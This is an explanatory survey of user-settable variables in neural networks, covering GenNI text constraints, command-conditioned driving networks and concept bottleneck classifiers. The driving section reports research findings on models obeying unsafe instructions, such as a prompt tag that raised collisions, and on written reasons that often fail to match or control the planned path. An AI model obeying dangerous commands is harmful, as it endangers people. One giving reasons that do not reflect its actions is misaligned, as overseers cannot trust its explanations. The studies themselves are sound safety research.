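Users build a constraint on the left side of GenNI's interface. The right side shows the text the model generates under that constraint for other records, with a coloured underline marking each word's state. Strobelt and colleagues call this a loop of refining and forecasting.

In the paper's example, Alice, a hypothetical chatbot developer, wants descriptions that mention only the cuisine and the type of establishment. Without constraints, the model also mentions the location. Alice can fix this without knowing any state names. She types "the phoenix is a french pub", and the inference network returns the states that best explain her sentence, F F J K E C T. In this model, F is for the name, E for the food, and T for the full stop.

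Alice applies the sequence to other records and finds that it fails for a restaurant called Strada. The restaurant has a one-word name and no listed cuisine, so the model writes "strada" twice and invents a type of food. She corrects the sentence, and GenNI merges the two sequences into `F(FJKE|JK)CT`.

The merged constraint covers both examples but generalizes poorly. It permits a two-word name with a cuisine or a one-word name without one, but not a one-word name with a cuisine. Alice can instead edit the pattern by hand, letting the name state repeat and making the food state optional. This covers the missing case, but the model now determines whether the text mentions the cuisine, because the pattern can't depend on the record's contents.

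Alice can export her constraint to a working chatbot, where it applies to every later record. A badly written constraint would spoil many outputs, so the forecasts are important. They can also reveal faults that no constraint on the states will fix. In one published screenshot, the model writes "a english pub", and in another it prints a placeholder for an unknown word where a restaurant's name should be.

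Strobelt and colleagues tested GenNI in two use cases, both carried out by a model architect, someone who builds such networks. The first was a toy problem with eight date formats. The architect confirmed that the states formed sensible groups and that a constraint could fix the format. The second used restaurant records and required each description to give the location and say whether the place was family-friendly. The architect typed a positive and a negative sentence, and the inferred states differed only by an extra one for "not". Making that state optional let the constraint cover both cases, and the forecasts were correct for both values. But the constraint accepts a sentence with or without "not" for any restaurant, so whether the description gets this fact right still depends on the network.

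The use cases show that an expert can build constraints that work on the examples displayed. GenNI is also meant for "technical editors", who know the task but not the model, but none took part in the evaluation. Strobelt and colleagues also did not measure how often constrained outputs were correct over a whole test set, or compare the effort of building constraints with that of writing templates by hand.

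### Plans and constraints for large language models

Strobelt and colleagues expected their approach to work with larger transformers, because it relies on the probabilities of states and words rather than on a particular type of network. Later work has mostly used other methods to control the text.

The simplest constraint is an instruction. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) prompts a language model to express every fact in the data, add none and preserve all numbers. Anyone could add a line such as "Mention the price before the food", but nothing in the writing process blocks a sentence that violates it. In *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models for Data-to-Text Generation*, Mahapatra and Garain (2024) found that keeping to the facts remained difficult for five families of models, though the newest, Llama 2, is now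 old.

Ctrl-G, the system in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024), can still enforce constraints strictly. It accepts them as finite automata, the kind of step-by-step check that put Rosa's price before her food. It trains a hidden Markov model to imitate a language model, then uses the imitation to guide the original towards text that satisfies the constraint. With this guidance, a model with 7 billion parameters beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at inserting and continuing text under constraints. Because the constraints apply to the output text, users don't have to work out what a hidden state means, but they do have to specify which words count as mentioning a price.

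Other researchers have language models write the generator. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025) uses Llama 3 to produce rules from training examples, and *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) has a group of agents program the whole system. The generator's choices are then written in readable code, as they were before neural networks, so a developer who wants the price mentioned first can change the rule.

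A plan can also replace the states. In *Writing Like the Best* (2025), a language model first turns a source text into an outline of questions, which then guides the writing. *EpiNarrate* (2026), a system that describes epidemic projections, derives facts from the data and selects the interesting ones before it writes. A grammar blocks invalid comparisons at this stage. People can check both the outline and the facts, and they may also be able to check a reasoning model's written reasoning.

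*LongEval* (2025) reports much higher overall scores for long texts written from a plan. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 73 with a plan, while GPT-4o scored 61 without one. At least in this comparison, the plan's advantage was in producing enough text, as the Llama model scored 75 on length and GPT-4o scored 21. GPT-4o scored higher on following the required content (82 against 71) and avoiding repetition (82 against 72).

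Unlabelled latent variables have returned as a way to make language models stronger. Fleuret (2025), in *The Free Transformer*, adds random variables to a transformer, lets training determine their use and reports substantial improvements on several tasks. The Decoder's *Meta's Free Transformer introduces a new approach to LLM decision-making* gives the example of a film review: an ordinary model's review becomes positive or negative only as the model generates words, whereas the new design can set the direction first. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) similarly trains a model to predict learned "concepts" before words. People did not assign the variables' meanings in either case, so a user who wanted to set one would first have to find out what it stands for, as with state 50.

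## A driving network that takes turn commands

A driving network has to act many times a second, so it can't wait for its user the way a summarizer can wait for someone to select sentences. The camera image also doesn't show which way passengers want to turn, the choice they care about most.

Developers often train driving networks by imitation learning. They record what a camera saw and what a human driver did, then adjust the network F until its actions match the driver's:

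minimize Σ_i ℓ(F(o_i), a_i)

Here o_i is an observation, a_i is the driver's action, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between that action and the network's. This works for following a lane, where the view ahead largely determines the steering. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017) explains why it fails at junctions. Two drivers who see the same junction may turn in opposite directions because they have different destinations, which the recording doesn't include.

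Suppose steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and half the drivers at a junction steer −0.6 while the other half steer 0.6. The single output that minimizes the squared error is the average, 0, which steers the car straight ahead even if there is no road there. ALVINN, an early driving network, could instead output two directions at once at a fork, and its steering often swung between them.

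### The driver's intention as a variable

Codevilla and colleagues model a driver's action as depending on both the view and a latent variable h, which represents the driver's state of mind, including goals and intentions. Nobody can record all of h, so the researchers record a small part of it as a command c, which has four values: follow the road, or turn left, go straight or turn right at the next junction. During data collection, the driver gave the command by pressing a button on the steering wheel when approaching a junction, much as drivers use their indicators. The network F is then trained so that its output F(o_i, c_i), given observation o_i and command c_i, matches the driver's action a_i. On later drives, a passenger or a route planner supplies the command.

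In terms of the train lever, this design has a prediction network but no hook network. The driving network never estimates where the passenger wants to go, so the user always sets the variable instead of correcting a machine estimate. The labels also take little effort to collect, because the driver provides them during the drive.

Codevilla and colleagues compared two ways of feeding the command to the network. In the first, separate modules process the image, the current speed and the command, and a final module computes steering and acceleration from their combined outputs. This design doesn't force the network to use the command, so the command may have little influence if the image alone predicts the driver's action well enough in training.

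The second architecture uses the command as a switch. The image and speed modules produce a shared description J of the situation, and each command k has its own output branch A_k:

F(image, speed, k) = A_k(J(image, speed))

Each branch learns only from examples with its own command, so the right-turn branch never averages left and right turns. The list of commands is fixed, however, because every new command needs another branch and examples to train it. The follow-up paper *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (2019) describes the result as effectively a separate network for each command, with some shared layers for perception.

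### Two simulated towns and a small truck

The researchers trained their networks on two hours of human driving in one town of the CARLA simulator, then tested them there and in a second town not used for training. In each town, a network had to complete 50 trips between points at least a kilometre apart within a time limit. The last two columns give the average distance in kilometres between infractions (collisions or departures from the lane).

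| Network | Trips completed, training town | Trips completed, new town | Km per infraction, training town | Km per infraction, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No command | 20% | 26% | 5.76 | 0.89 |
| Direction of the destination | 24% | 30% | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| Command as extra input | 78% | 52% | 3.97 | 1.30 |
| Command as switch | 88% | 64% | 2.34 | 1.18 |

Without commands, the network reached its destination only when its choices at junctions happened to lead there. A network given an accurate arrow to the destination did little better. It eventually left the road to take a shortcut, because it had not learned to convert a direction into a series of turns. The variable therefore has to match the choice to be made at the junction.

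The network with the switch completed more trips than the one with the extra input, but only five or six more out of 50 in each town. It also committed infractions more often. The network without commands drove furthest between infractions in the training town, which Codevilla and colleagues attribute to it being free to take the simpler road at every junction.

They repeated the comparison with a one-fifth-scale remote-controlled truck on a residential route with 14 intersections. Over three runs, the switch missed no turns and needed an average of 0.67 human interventions per run. With the command as an extra input, the truck missed 11.1% of the turns and needed 2.33 interventions. The researchers didn't test a truck without commands. When they trained the switch without artificially varying the brightness, contrast and other properties of the training images, it missed 73% of the turns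 and needed 39 interventions in a single run.

### What "turn left" leaves open

The command sets the direction the car takes at the next junction. The network still determines the car's speed, its position in the lane, when it starts to turn and whether it lets a pedestrian cross first. A passenger who finds the car too fast has no variable for adjusting its speed.

The human driver who produced the simulator data avoided collisions but ignored traffic lights and stop signs, so the network had no examples of stopping at a red light to learn from. The user could not tell it to stop either, because none of the four commands means "stop".

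The training data contained only commands that the driver then carried out, and in the tests a planner issued commands along valid routes. The experiments therefore don't show what the network would do if a passenger asked for a left turn where there was none, or where a lorry blocked the way. Later studies have tested for two separate failures: ignoring a command the car could follow, and obeying one it should not.

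Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, tested the first failure on recordings of real junctions. They gave each model every direction that the map allowed and checked whether the planned path ended on the commanded route. Hydra-MDP, a strong planner that scores thousands of candidate paths and picks the best, failed to follow over 30% of the commands. In ordinary training data, each scene comes with only the command that the driver followed, so a model can learn to predict the path from the scene without using the command. Codevilla and colleagues saw the same weakness in treating the command as just another input.

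Wu and colleagues then added training scenes with several commands each. The share of commands followed rose from 69.6% to 74.8% for Hydra-MDP and from 73.9% to 87.6% for NaviHydra, the researchers' own planner. But a combined score for safety, progress and comfort fell by about three points out of 100 for both, and by almost eleven for an older model, Transfuser. The researchers attribute the drop to turning, which leaves tighter margins than driving straight. If they are right, the models had scored higher before partly because they avoided harder manoeuvres that users had asked for.

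### When the command is dangerous

Older self-driving systems used a separate planner with hand-written rules to check navigation commands against traffic lights and pedestrians. An end-to-end network has to learn this judgement from examples. *SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current vision-language-action models (VLAs) have learned it. VLAs combine a language model that can process images with an output for driving actions, and many accept written instructions as well as fixed commands.

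One test has 150 simulated routes on which the car receives an unsafe instruction just as a hazard appears. For example, it is told to "stay in your lane and keep speed at 8 m/s ignoring other factors" when an obstacle blocks the lane. The baseline was the camera-only model from *SimLingo* (2025), which was trained to follow instructions. It had 66 collisions in its default setting. Adding a prompt tag that prioritized following instructions raised the number to 166, while a tag that prioritized safety lowered it only to 60.

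The same model also often failed to follow harmless instructions. On routes with no traffic and only green lights, it carried out between 52% and 56% of them, depending on the tag, and made none of the lane changes. Xie and colleagues point out that either test alone would mislead, because a model can look safe by ignoring every instruction or responsive by obeying every instruction.

Their own model, SafeDriveVLA, has a variable for conflicts between instructions and safety. Before planning a path, it chooses one of three modes: "strict" follows the instruction, "cautious" follows it while giving way to hazards, and "fallback" overrides it. The researchers labeled the modes for training by applying rules to recorded expert drives. Adding the mode variable reduced traffic violations on the unsafe-instruction routes from 47 to 10, but collisions fell only from 46 to 40. The share of harmless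 instructions followed changed little, from 55% to 60%.

That share rose to 83% with a second addition, a separate network that predicts what would happen if the car followed the instruction strictly. The driving model receives this prediction before it chooses a mode. The researchers think the model had been too cautious because it couldn't foresee when obeying was safe. It still followed speed requests poorly, since the prediction contains no information about the requested speed. SafeDriveVLA missed requested speeds by an average of 4.28 metres per second, while SimLingo missed them by less than 1.7.

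### A reason before the path

NVIDIA's model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) exposes many of the choices that a turn command leaves open. It first writes a short reason, for example that the car should nudge right to avoid construction barriers, and then computes a path for about the next six seconds. The reasons in its training data are based on a fixed list of seven decisions about speed, such as yielding or following the car ahead, and eight about sideways movement, such as changing lanes or shifting within a lane.

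Writing the reason improved the driving. On difficult scenes, the best of six predicted paths was on average 0.994 metres from the human driver's path for a model that predicted only paths, 0.928 metres for one that first listed its manoeuvres, and 0.868 metres for one that first wrote a reason. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% of cases, down from 17%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which is well within the margin of error.

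The model's stated reason can still differ from the path it predicts. NVIDIA's researchers used rules to check whether the manoeuvre in the text matched the path, and initially it did in 62% of cases. When they trained the model further and rewarded only good reasons, the figure dropped to 53%. When they also rewarded agreement between the text and the path, it rose to 85%. This reward doesn't require the text to control the path, however. The part of the model that computes the path also receives the processed camera images, so it can use them to bypass the written reason.

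*Counterfactual VLA* (2025) uses a more compact intermediate plan, a timetable of manoeuvres for the next 6.4 seconds. For example, the car might hold its speed for 0.9 seconds and then accelerate, while changing lanes during the first 4.4 seconds. According to Xie and colleagues, the model reconsiders and revises its proposed manoeuvres before it acts. A person could easily edit a timetable like this, but here the model edits it.

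### Changing the reason and measuring the path

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) overwrote the written reasons of four driving models, kept the images and everything else fixed, and computed a new path. In one edit, "nudge left" because of a truck on the right became "nudge right" because of a truck on the left. Since any change of wording might shift the path a little, they subtracted the shift that a paraphrase caused. For scale, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

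The table gives average shifts in metres. ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes.

| Model | Decision rewritten | Reason deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
| ORION | −0.02 | 0.18 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 3.28 |

Changing the decision had no more effect on ORION than a paraphrase did. AutoVLA responded more when the reason was removed than when it was changed. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded substantially to all three kinds of changes to the decision that the researchers tried, and its largest response was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a harsh standard, though. Moving from one side of a lane to the other takes a metre or two, so a modest shift could be the right response to some edits.

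Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unedited reasons with their paths. When Alpamayo-1.5 stated a direction, left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is about chance. This measure may wrongly count small nudges as mismatches, because the car returns to its lane afterward. AutoVLA's stated direction predicted its path well, matching it in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, but rewriting its decisions had little effect on the path.

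An earlier study, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), also found a weak link between written reasoning and planning. Removing the reasoning changed planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's own motion and its route lowered them sharply.

Xie and colleagues got clearer results when they overwrote SafeDriveVLA's mode, though they show only examples. Behind a vehicle that blocked the road, the model selected "fallback" and its planned paths barely advanced. When the researchers set the mode to "strict" or "cautious", the planned paths went forward. A network may follow a three-valued variable that directly affects the next action more easily than a sentence, but nobody has compared the two in the same model.

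In all these tests, researchers edited the variable in recordings or simulations, and no passenger changed a written reason or a mode in a moving car.

### Who may overwrite a decision in motion

The question is becoming practical. Xie and colleagues report that Li Auto has released a VLA to customers' cars and that NVIDIA is bringing Alpamayo to a production Mercedes-Benz.

A passenger couldn't correct Alpamayo-R1's reasoning before the car acts on it, because the model takes only 99 milliseconds to process the images, write the reasoning and compute a path. A turn command is usable because the passenger can give it well before the junction and let the network control when to turn.

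It is harder to settle who should be able to set each variable. Xie and colleagues consider both inattentive drivers who give unsafe instructions and malicious users who do so deliberately. In SafeDriveVLA, the user sets the instruction and the network sets the mode, which determines whether the car obeys. A passenger who could also set the mode could order the car towards the vehicle blocking its way. SimLingo's priority tag gives similar power to anyone who can write in the prompt, and its use led to 100 additional collisions in the test. Passengers should be able to choose the route, but they must not be able to set the variables that determine whether a request is safe.

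This division is a disadvantage when the network is wrong and the passenger has seen the danger. SafeDriveVLA's mode differed from the rule-based label in about 10% of 600 test frames, and in 23% of the frames with a left turn. A car could treat requests to slow down differently from requests to proceed, because slowing down is usually safer. However, sudden braking on a motorway can also cause a crash.

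Even if users can't set the mode, the network may choose the wrong one. SafeDriveVLA still had 38 collisions on the 150 routes with unsafe instructions, and its designers say its predictions don't formally guarantee safety. Another safeguard is to check the planned action itself, whatever instruction or mode produced it. Xie and colleagues cite SafeAuto, which checks predicted actions against traffic rules written in formal logic.

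## Image classifiers whose predicted concepts can be corrected

A radiologist grading an X-ray has time to correct a network's misreading of the image before acting on it, unlike a passenger in a car that a network is driving. *Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Pang Wei Koh, Thao Nguyen and colleagues, describes classifiers designed for such corrections. For a knee X-ray, the classifier first estimates named concepts, such as how much the joint space has narrowed and whether the bone has grown spurs, and then computes an arthritis grade from those estimates alone. If it mistakes a flaw in the image for a spur, the radiologist can overwrite that estimate and get a new grade.

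### Two functions and three ways to train them

The classifier computes concept values ĉ = g(x) from an image x, then computes a prediction ŷ = f(ĉ) from those values. The functions g and f correspond to the hook network and the prediction network of the train lever, except that f never receives x, so the design has no side channel. Developers can convert an ordinary network into this form by resizing one of its layers to one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept.

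Each training example needs an image, the concept values c that people assigned to it, and the right answer y. The concept loss L_C measures how far ĉ is from c, and the task loss L_Y measures how far ŷ is from y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to use these losses:

- Independent training fits g to the images and their concept values, and fits f to the true concept values and the answers. After training, f receives g's estimates instead of the true values.
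- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to g's estimates.
- Joint training fits both functions at once and minimizes L_Y + λ·L_C, where the number λ sets how much the concepts matter.

As λ approaches zero, joint training produces an ordinary network whose middle layer has no assigned meaning. As λ grows, the result approaches that of sequential training.

The three methods train f on different inputs. Suppose g's estimates of bone spurs are often wrong. In sequential training, f is trained on these estimates and may learn to give spurs little weight. This helps when nobody intervenes, but correcting the estimate then has little effect on f's output. In independent training, f is trained only on the radiologists' values and gives spurs their full weight, so both g's mistakes and any corrections affect its output more.

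Joint training can also change what an estimate means. For example, suppose the correct grade always equals the amount of narrowing. If λ is small, g may learn to output half the narrowing, and f may learn to double its input. For a knee with a narrowing of 1, g outputs 0.5 and f correctly returns a grade of 1. If a radiologist then replaces 0.5 with the true value of 1, f returns a grade of 2.

### Knees and birds

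The knee X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which followed people who had arthritis of the knee or were at risk of it. The data cover 36,369 knee observations from 4,172 patients, with grades from 0 to 3. Koh and colleagues used ten concepts, which describe narrowing, bone spurs and hardened bone in different parts of the joint. They dropped eight others, such as cysts, because too few X-rays showed them for the network to learn to recognize them.

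The bird data contain 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowd workers had marked 312 yes-or-no attributes in each photograph, but they were not bird experts and sometimes disagreed, for instance on whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. The researchers therefore took a majority vote for each species and gave all its birds the same values. They kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species.

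The table gives the errors before any corrections. The knee error is the root mean square error, measured in grades, and the bird error is the share of photographs assigned to the wrong species.

| Model | Knee error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Bottleneck, sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
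| Ordinary network that also predicts concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays, and the sequential version matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. Knee grading is a favourable case because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. On the bird photos, joint training lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and the other two methods lowered it by more than six.

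The network in the last row made the fewest errors on birds, but it predicts the concepts on a separate branch. Users can read the concepts, but overwriting them doesn't change the predicted species.

Koh and colleagues also tried using linear probes to read the concepts from an ordinary network. On the bird images, the probes got about 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. If designers know in advance which concepts users will want, it is better to train the network to predict them than to probe for them afterward.

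The bottleneck also made the bird classifiers less dependent on backgrounds. In one experiment, the researchers cut out the birds and pasted each species onto its own kind of scene, such as a forest path, then reassigned the scenes for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, while the joint and independent bottlenecks each misidentified 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so g was trained on it against many backgrounds. A different set of concepts might not give the same protection.

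### What corrections did to the errors

In the correction tests, a program replaced the model's concept estimates with values from the dataset; no radiologist or birdwatcher took part. For the knee images, the program corrected concepts in a fixed order, starting with those that had helped most on separate validation data. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

The independent model had the lowest error when all ten concepts were corrected, although it had been slightly worse than the others without corrections. A joint model with λ set to 0.01 got slightly worse when the program supplied the true values. Corrections also helped less when f was a single linear layer instead of the usual three layers, even though accuracy beforehand was similar, and the researchers could not explain why. Accuracy before corrections therefore doesn't show on its own how well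 a model will respond to them.

For the bird images, the program corrected related attributes as a group, so one correction about wing colour set every wing-colour attribute. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several corrections. The program picked the groups at random, and many of them were probably irrelevant to the bird in the image.

Both tests probably overstate what a person could achieve. Most of the knee concepts had been assessed only in participants who had arthritis in at least one knee at some point, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else, so some of the "true" values reflected a diagnosis. The bird corrections gave the usual features of each bird's species, so the program needed the correct species to make them. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic. They also write that only studies with people could establish whether a radiologist and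 a model together outperform either alone.

The way a prediction changes after a user corrects a concept doesn't show what causes the disease. For example, swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling could then make the arthritis grade more accurate, even though reducing the patient's swelling would not cure the arthritis.

### Overwriting a score

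In the knee model, f takes concept values on the scale that radiologists use, so the program could enter the true value directly. The bird model is more complicated. For each attribute, g produces an unbounded score ℓ, which the sigmoid function converts into a probability:

σ(ℓ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ))

A score of 0 means a probability of 0.5, a score of 3 means about 0.95, and complete certainty would require an infinite score. In the sequential and joint models, f takes the scores as input rather than the probabilities, so a user can't enter 1 for "present". Koh and colleagues instead used the 95th percentile of the attribute's scores in the training data for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent".

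A linear classifier that uses three concepts to choose between two species might receive a photograph of a blue jay whose crest is hard to see and whose breast looks red in the evening light.

| Concept | Score from g | Weight for blue jay | Weight for bluebird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue wing | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Crest | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Red breast | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The classifier multiplies each score by its weight and adds the products:

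blue jay: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25

bluebird: 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25

With two species, the probability of the higher-scoring one is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. The difference is 2.5, so the classifier gives "bluebird" a probability of 92%.

The user sees the crest and marks it as present. If the 95th percentile of the crest scores is 3, the totals become 1.75 for the blue jay and 0.25 for the bluebird, and the classifier now gives the blue jay a probability of 82%. The classification is now correct, although the classifier's prediction about the breast is still wrong.

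If the user had entered a score of 1, the totals would have been 0.75 and 1.25, and "bluebird" would have stayed ahead at 62%. A score of 1 corresponds to only a 73% probability of a crest. Correcting the blue wing would not have helped either, because it has the same weight for both species.

The percentile is arbitrary, and a different one would make the same correction stronger or weaker. Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model in which f takes probabilities as input, so that users could enter 0 or 1 directly. Corrections worked better, but the error before corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

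### Concepts that nobody labelled

Few image collections come with concept labels, so researchers often ask a language model for them. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a language model each class name and ask for the features that identify the class, the things usually found around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 4,751 concepts remained after filtering. An object detector then marks which concepts appear in each training image.

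The lists depend partly on chance. When Shi and colleagues generated the concepts for another collection five times, the average overlap in meaning between two lists was 0.48, where 1 is a complete match. Some suggestions are also useless for images, such as "warm to the touch" in a list for photographs of skin lesions. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) points out that such lists are usually made without considering the training images or the network, so they may contain concepts that the network can't distinguish.

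Another source of concepts is a network that has already learned the task. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, describe a method developed at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan. It starts from a finished classifier and has four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activations. This is a small network that rebuilds the activations a from a list of numbers h, most of which are zero for any given image. Training minimizes ‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where â is the reconstruction and the second term penalizes large or numerous entries in h. Ideally, each entry responds to one visual feature.
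2. Name the features. GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, receives ten images that strongly activate a feature and ten that don't, and describes the difference without using class names.
3. Have GPT-4.1 mark each named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images.
4. Train a new g on these labels and a linear f that uses few concepts.

The researchers build the bottleneck from new units trained on the labels instead of the autoencoder's features, because each feature's name is only a guess about what it responds to. The new units match the names more closely. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $45 for the 278 bird concepts and $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

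In one example, the resulting model misclassified a skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting this concept to zero corrected the prediction.

*Discover-then-Name* (2024) had earlier extracted concepts with an autoencoder, but only from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. On bird images, with about five concepts per prediction, De Santis and colleagues measured at most 48% accuracy for this approach and 74% for their own.

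Concepts extracted from a network are more likely to be ones it can recognize, but they may not be the ones users want to correct. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined autoencoders for large models that handle images and text. Most of the autoencoders' features were hard to interpret, hard to steer with, or both, and concepts users wanted were often missing. A radiologist can correct "joint space narrowing" only if one of the extracted features corresponds to it.

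### Captions as the bottleneck

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) uses captions instead of a fixed list of concepts. A model that handles images and text writes several captions for each image, usually five, describing colours, shapes, patterns and parts. A filter replaces class names and broader categories with neutral phrases such as "the object". A separate text classifier predicts the class from each caption, and the system averages the results. The classifier receives only these captions, so users can read its entire input and edit it in ordinary words.

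To find which phrases matter, the researchers deleted a phrase from a caption and measured how far the score of the correct class fell. They grouped similar phrases and ranked the groups for each class. For the editing test, they took the 20 classes with the most errors in each of three collections and added the top-ranked phrase of the true class to every caption, without retraining the classifier.

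| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 60.6% | 72.8% |
| Everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-100) | 62.3% | 75.2% |
| Birds | 41.7% | 55.5% |

These gains show that one added phrase can change the prediction, but not how much a user would gain, because the researchers used the correct class to choose the phrase. The phrase describes a typical member of the class and may not fit the particular photograph. The 20 classes with the most errors also offered the most room for improvement.

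### Raising the scores of several concepts

Shi and colleagues' model builds on CLIP and has two bottlenecks, one that scores an image on every concept and one that does the same for a class name. The model multiplies the two scores for each concept, adds up the five largest products, and picks the class with the highest total. Users can edit either set of scores. The model misclassified one photograph as "barbershop" because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the photograph showed no such sign. Removing that concept from the scores for "barbershop" corrected the prediction.

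In a larger test, the researchers took every test image in ImageNet and the bird collection and added a fixed amount to the image score of each concept labelled as present. The basic amount, δ, was the 90th percentile of the model's positive image scores. As a control, they shuffled the labels among the concepts, which raised the same number of scores per image but usually for the wrong concepts.

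| Edit | ImageNet accuracy | Bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Add 0.5δ | 87.1% | 83.2% |
| Add 0.5δ, shuffled labels | 81.1% | 53.5% |
| Add δ | 84.7% | 77.2% |
| Add 2δ | 77.3% | 71.7% |
| Replace all scores with the labels (1 or 0) | 49.4% | 58.6% |

The mildest edit corrected 41% of the errors on ImageNet and turned 2.7% of the correct answers into wrong ones. On birds, the figures were 61% and 9.9%. With shuffled labels, the gain disappeared on ImageNet and accuracy fell sharply on birds, so raising arbitrary scores is not enough to improve accuracy.

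Stronger edits did more damage, and replacing all the scores did the most. Replacing them discards how strongly the image shows each concept and treats every unlabelled concept as absent. When people checked a sample of high-scoring concepts that the detector had not searched for, 73% were visible in the image.

However, in each training image, the detector looks only for concepts that the language model listed for the image's true class, and the test labels appear to come from the same procedure. Edits based on these labels therefore give the classifier information about the true class, which a user who doesn't know the class couldn't supply. In a separate check on ImageNet, Shi and colleagues removed every concept not listed for the true class, and accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.5%, almost as much as with the best edit. Shuffling destroys this information along with the meanings of the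 concepts, so the control can't show how much of the gain came from each.

### How much accuracy a bottleneck still costs

The fairest comparison is between a bottleneck model and the network it was built from. Each cell of the next table gives the bottleneck model's accuracy, followed by that of an ordinary classifier on the same network. De Santis and colleagues used ResNet networks, and Shi and colleagues used CLIP and DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without labels.

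| Bottleneck | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| De Santis and colleagues | 73.7% / 76.7% | 72.2% / 76.2% |
| Shi and colleagues, CLIP | 75.0% / 84.5% | 81.9% / 83.9% |
| Shi and colleagues, DINOv2 | 84.6% / 86.7% | 83.1% / 84.5% |

On ImageNet, the remaining accuracy gap is one to four points, but it can be larger on specialized tasks. De Santis and colleagues' model scored 72.8% on skin lesions, compared with 79.4% for the ordinary network. When Shi and colleagues used a general list of 15,000 concepts and no training on the bird photographs, their model identified 36.3% of the birds, compared with 62.3% for CLIP. They suspect that the list lacked the details that distinguish similar species.

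Captions can lose even more detail. Cagliyan and colleagues report 84.2% accuracy on flowers for their model and 99.2% for the best concept-based model they compared it with. But on photographs of food, their model was the most accurate of those compared, at 93.7%. The models use different networks, so these differences don't isolate the effect of the captions.

The results also depend on how many concepts a prediction may use. De Santis and colleagues limited their model so that, on average, five concepts account for at least 95% of the total contribution to a class's score. Allowing more concepts raised accuracy, but the concepts' names mattered less. With ten or more concepts per prediction on the bird data, a model trained on random words did about as well as one trained on real concepts. This is a sign of leakage, in which concept values carry information beyond their stated meanings.

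Such comparisons are even less informative when the concept labels depend on the class. In an earlier design, an automatic detector looked for each concept only in images of the classes assigned to it. De Santis and colleagues found that this design was nearly as accurate as an ordinary network even when its concepts were random words and each prediction used only one or two of them. A unit trained to respond only to images of one class has in effect learned to detect that class, whatever concept the unit is named after. Shi and colleagues' training labels depend on the class in a similar way, which may account for some of their model's accuracy.

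*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) narrows the accuracy gap without a side channel by training the bottleneck model to imitate the outputs of an ordinary network, a technique called distillation. The ordinary network is needed only during training, so every later prediction still passes through the concepts.

In March 2026, De Santis said in MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* that ordinary networks still outperformed his team's model. *AnyBottle*, published in October 2026, claims to have closed the gap. Its method works in rounds, adding concepts where the bottleneck model still disagrees with its teacher, an ordinary network. It reports matching or exceeding the teacher's accuracy on six datasets, in most cases with far fewer concepts than earlier methods. An ordinary network stronger than the chosen teacher could still be more accurate.

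## Why correcting a concept may not correct the answer

A user can give a classifier the true value of a concept and still get a wrong answer, or even turn a right answer into a wrong one. This can happen because the concept's old value carried information that the correction erases, because related concepts keep their wrong values, or because the answer depends mostly on a side channel.

### What a probability can hide

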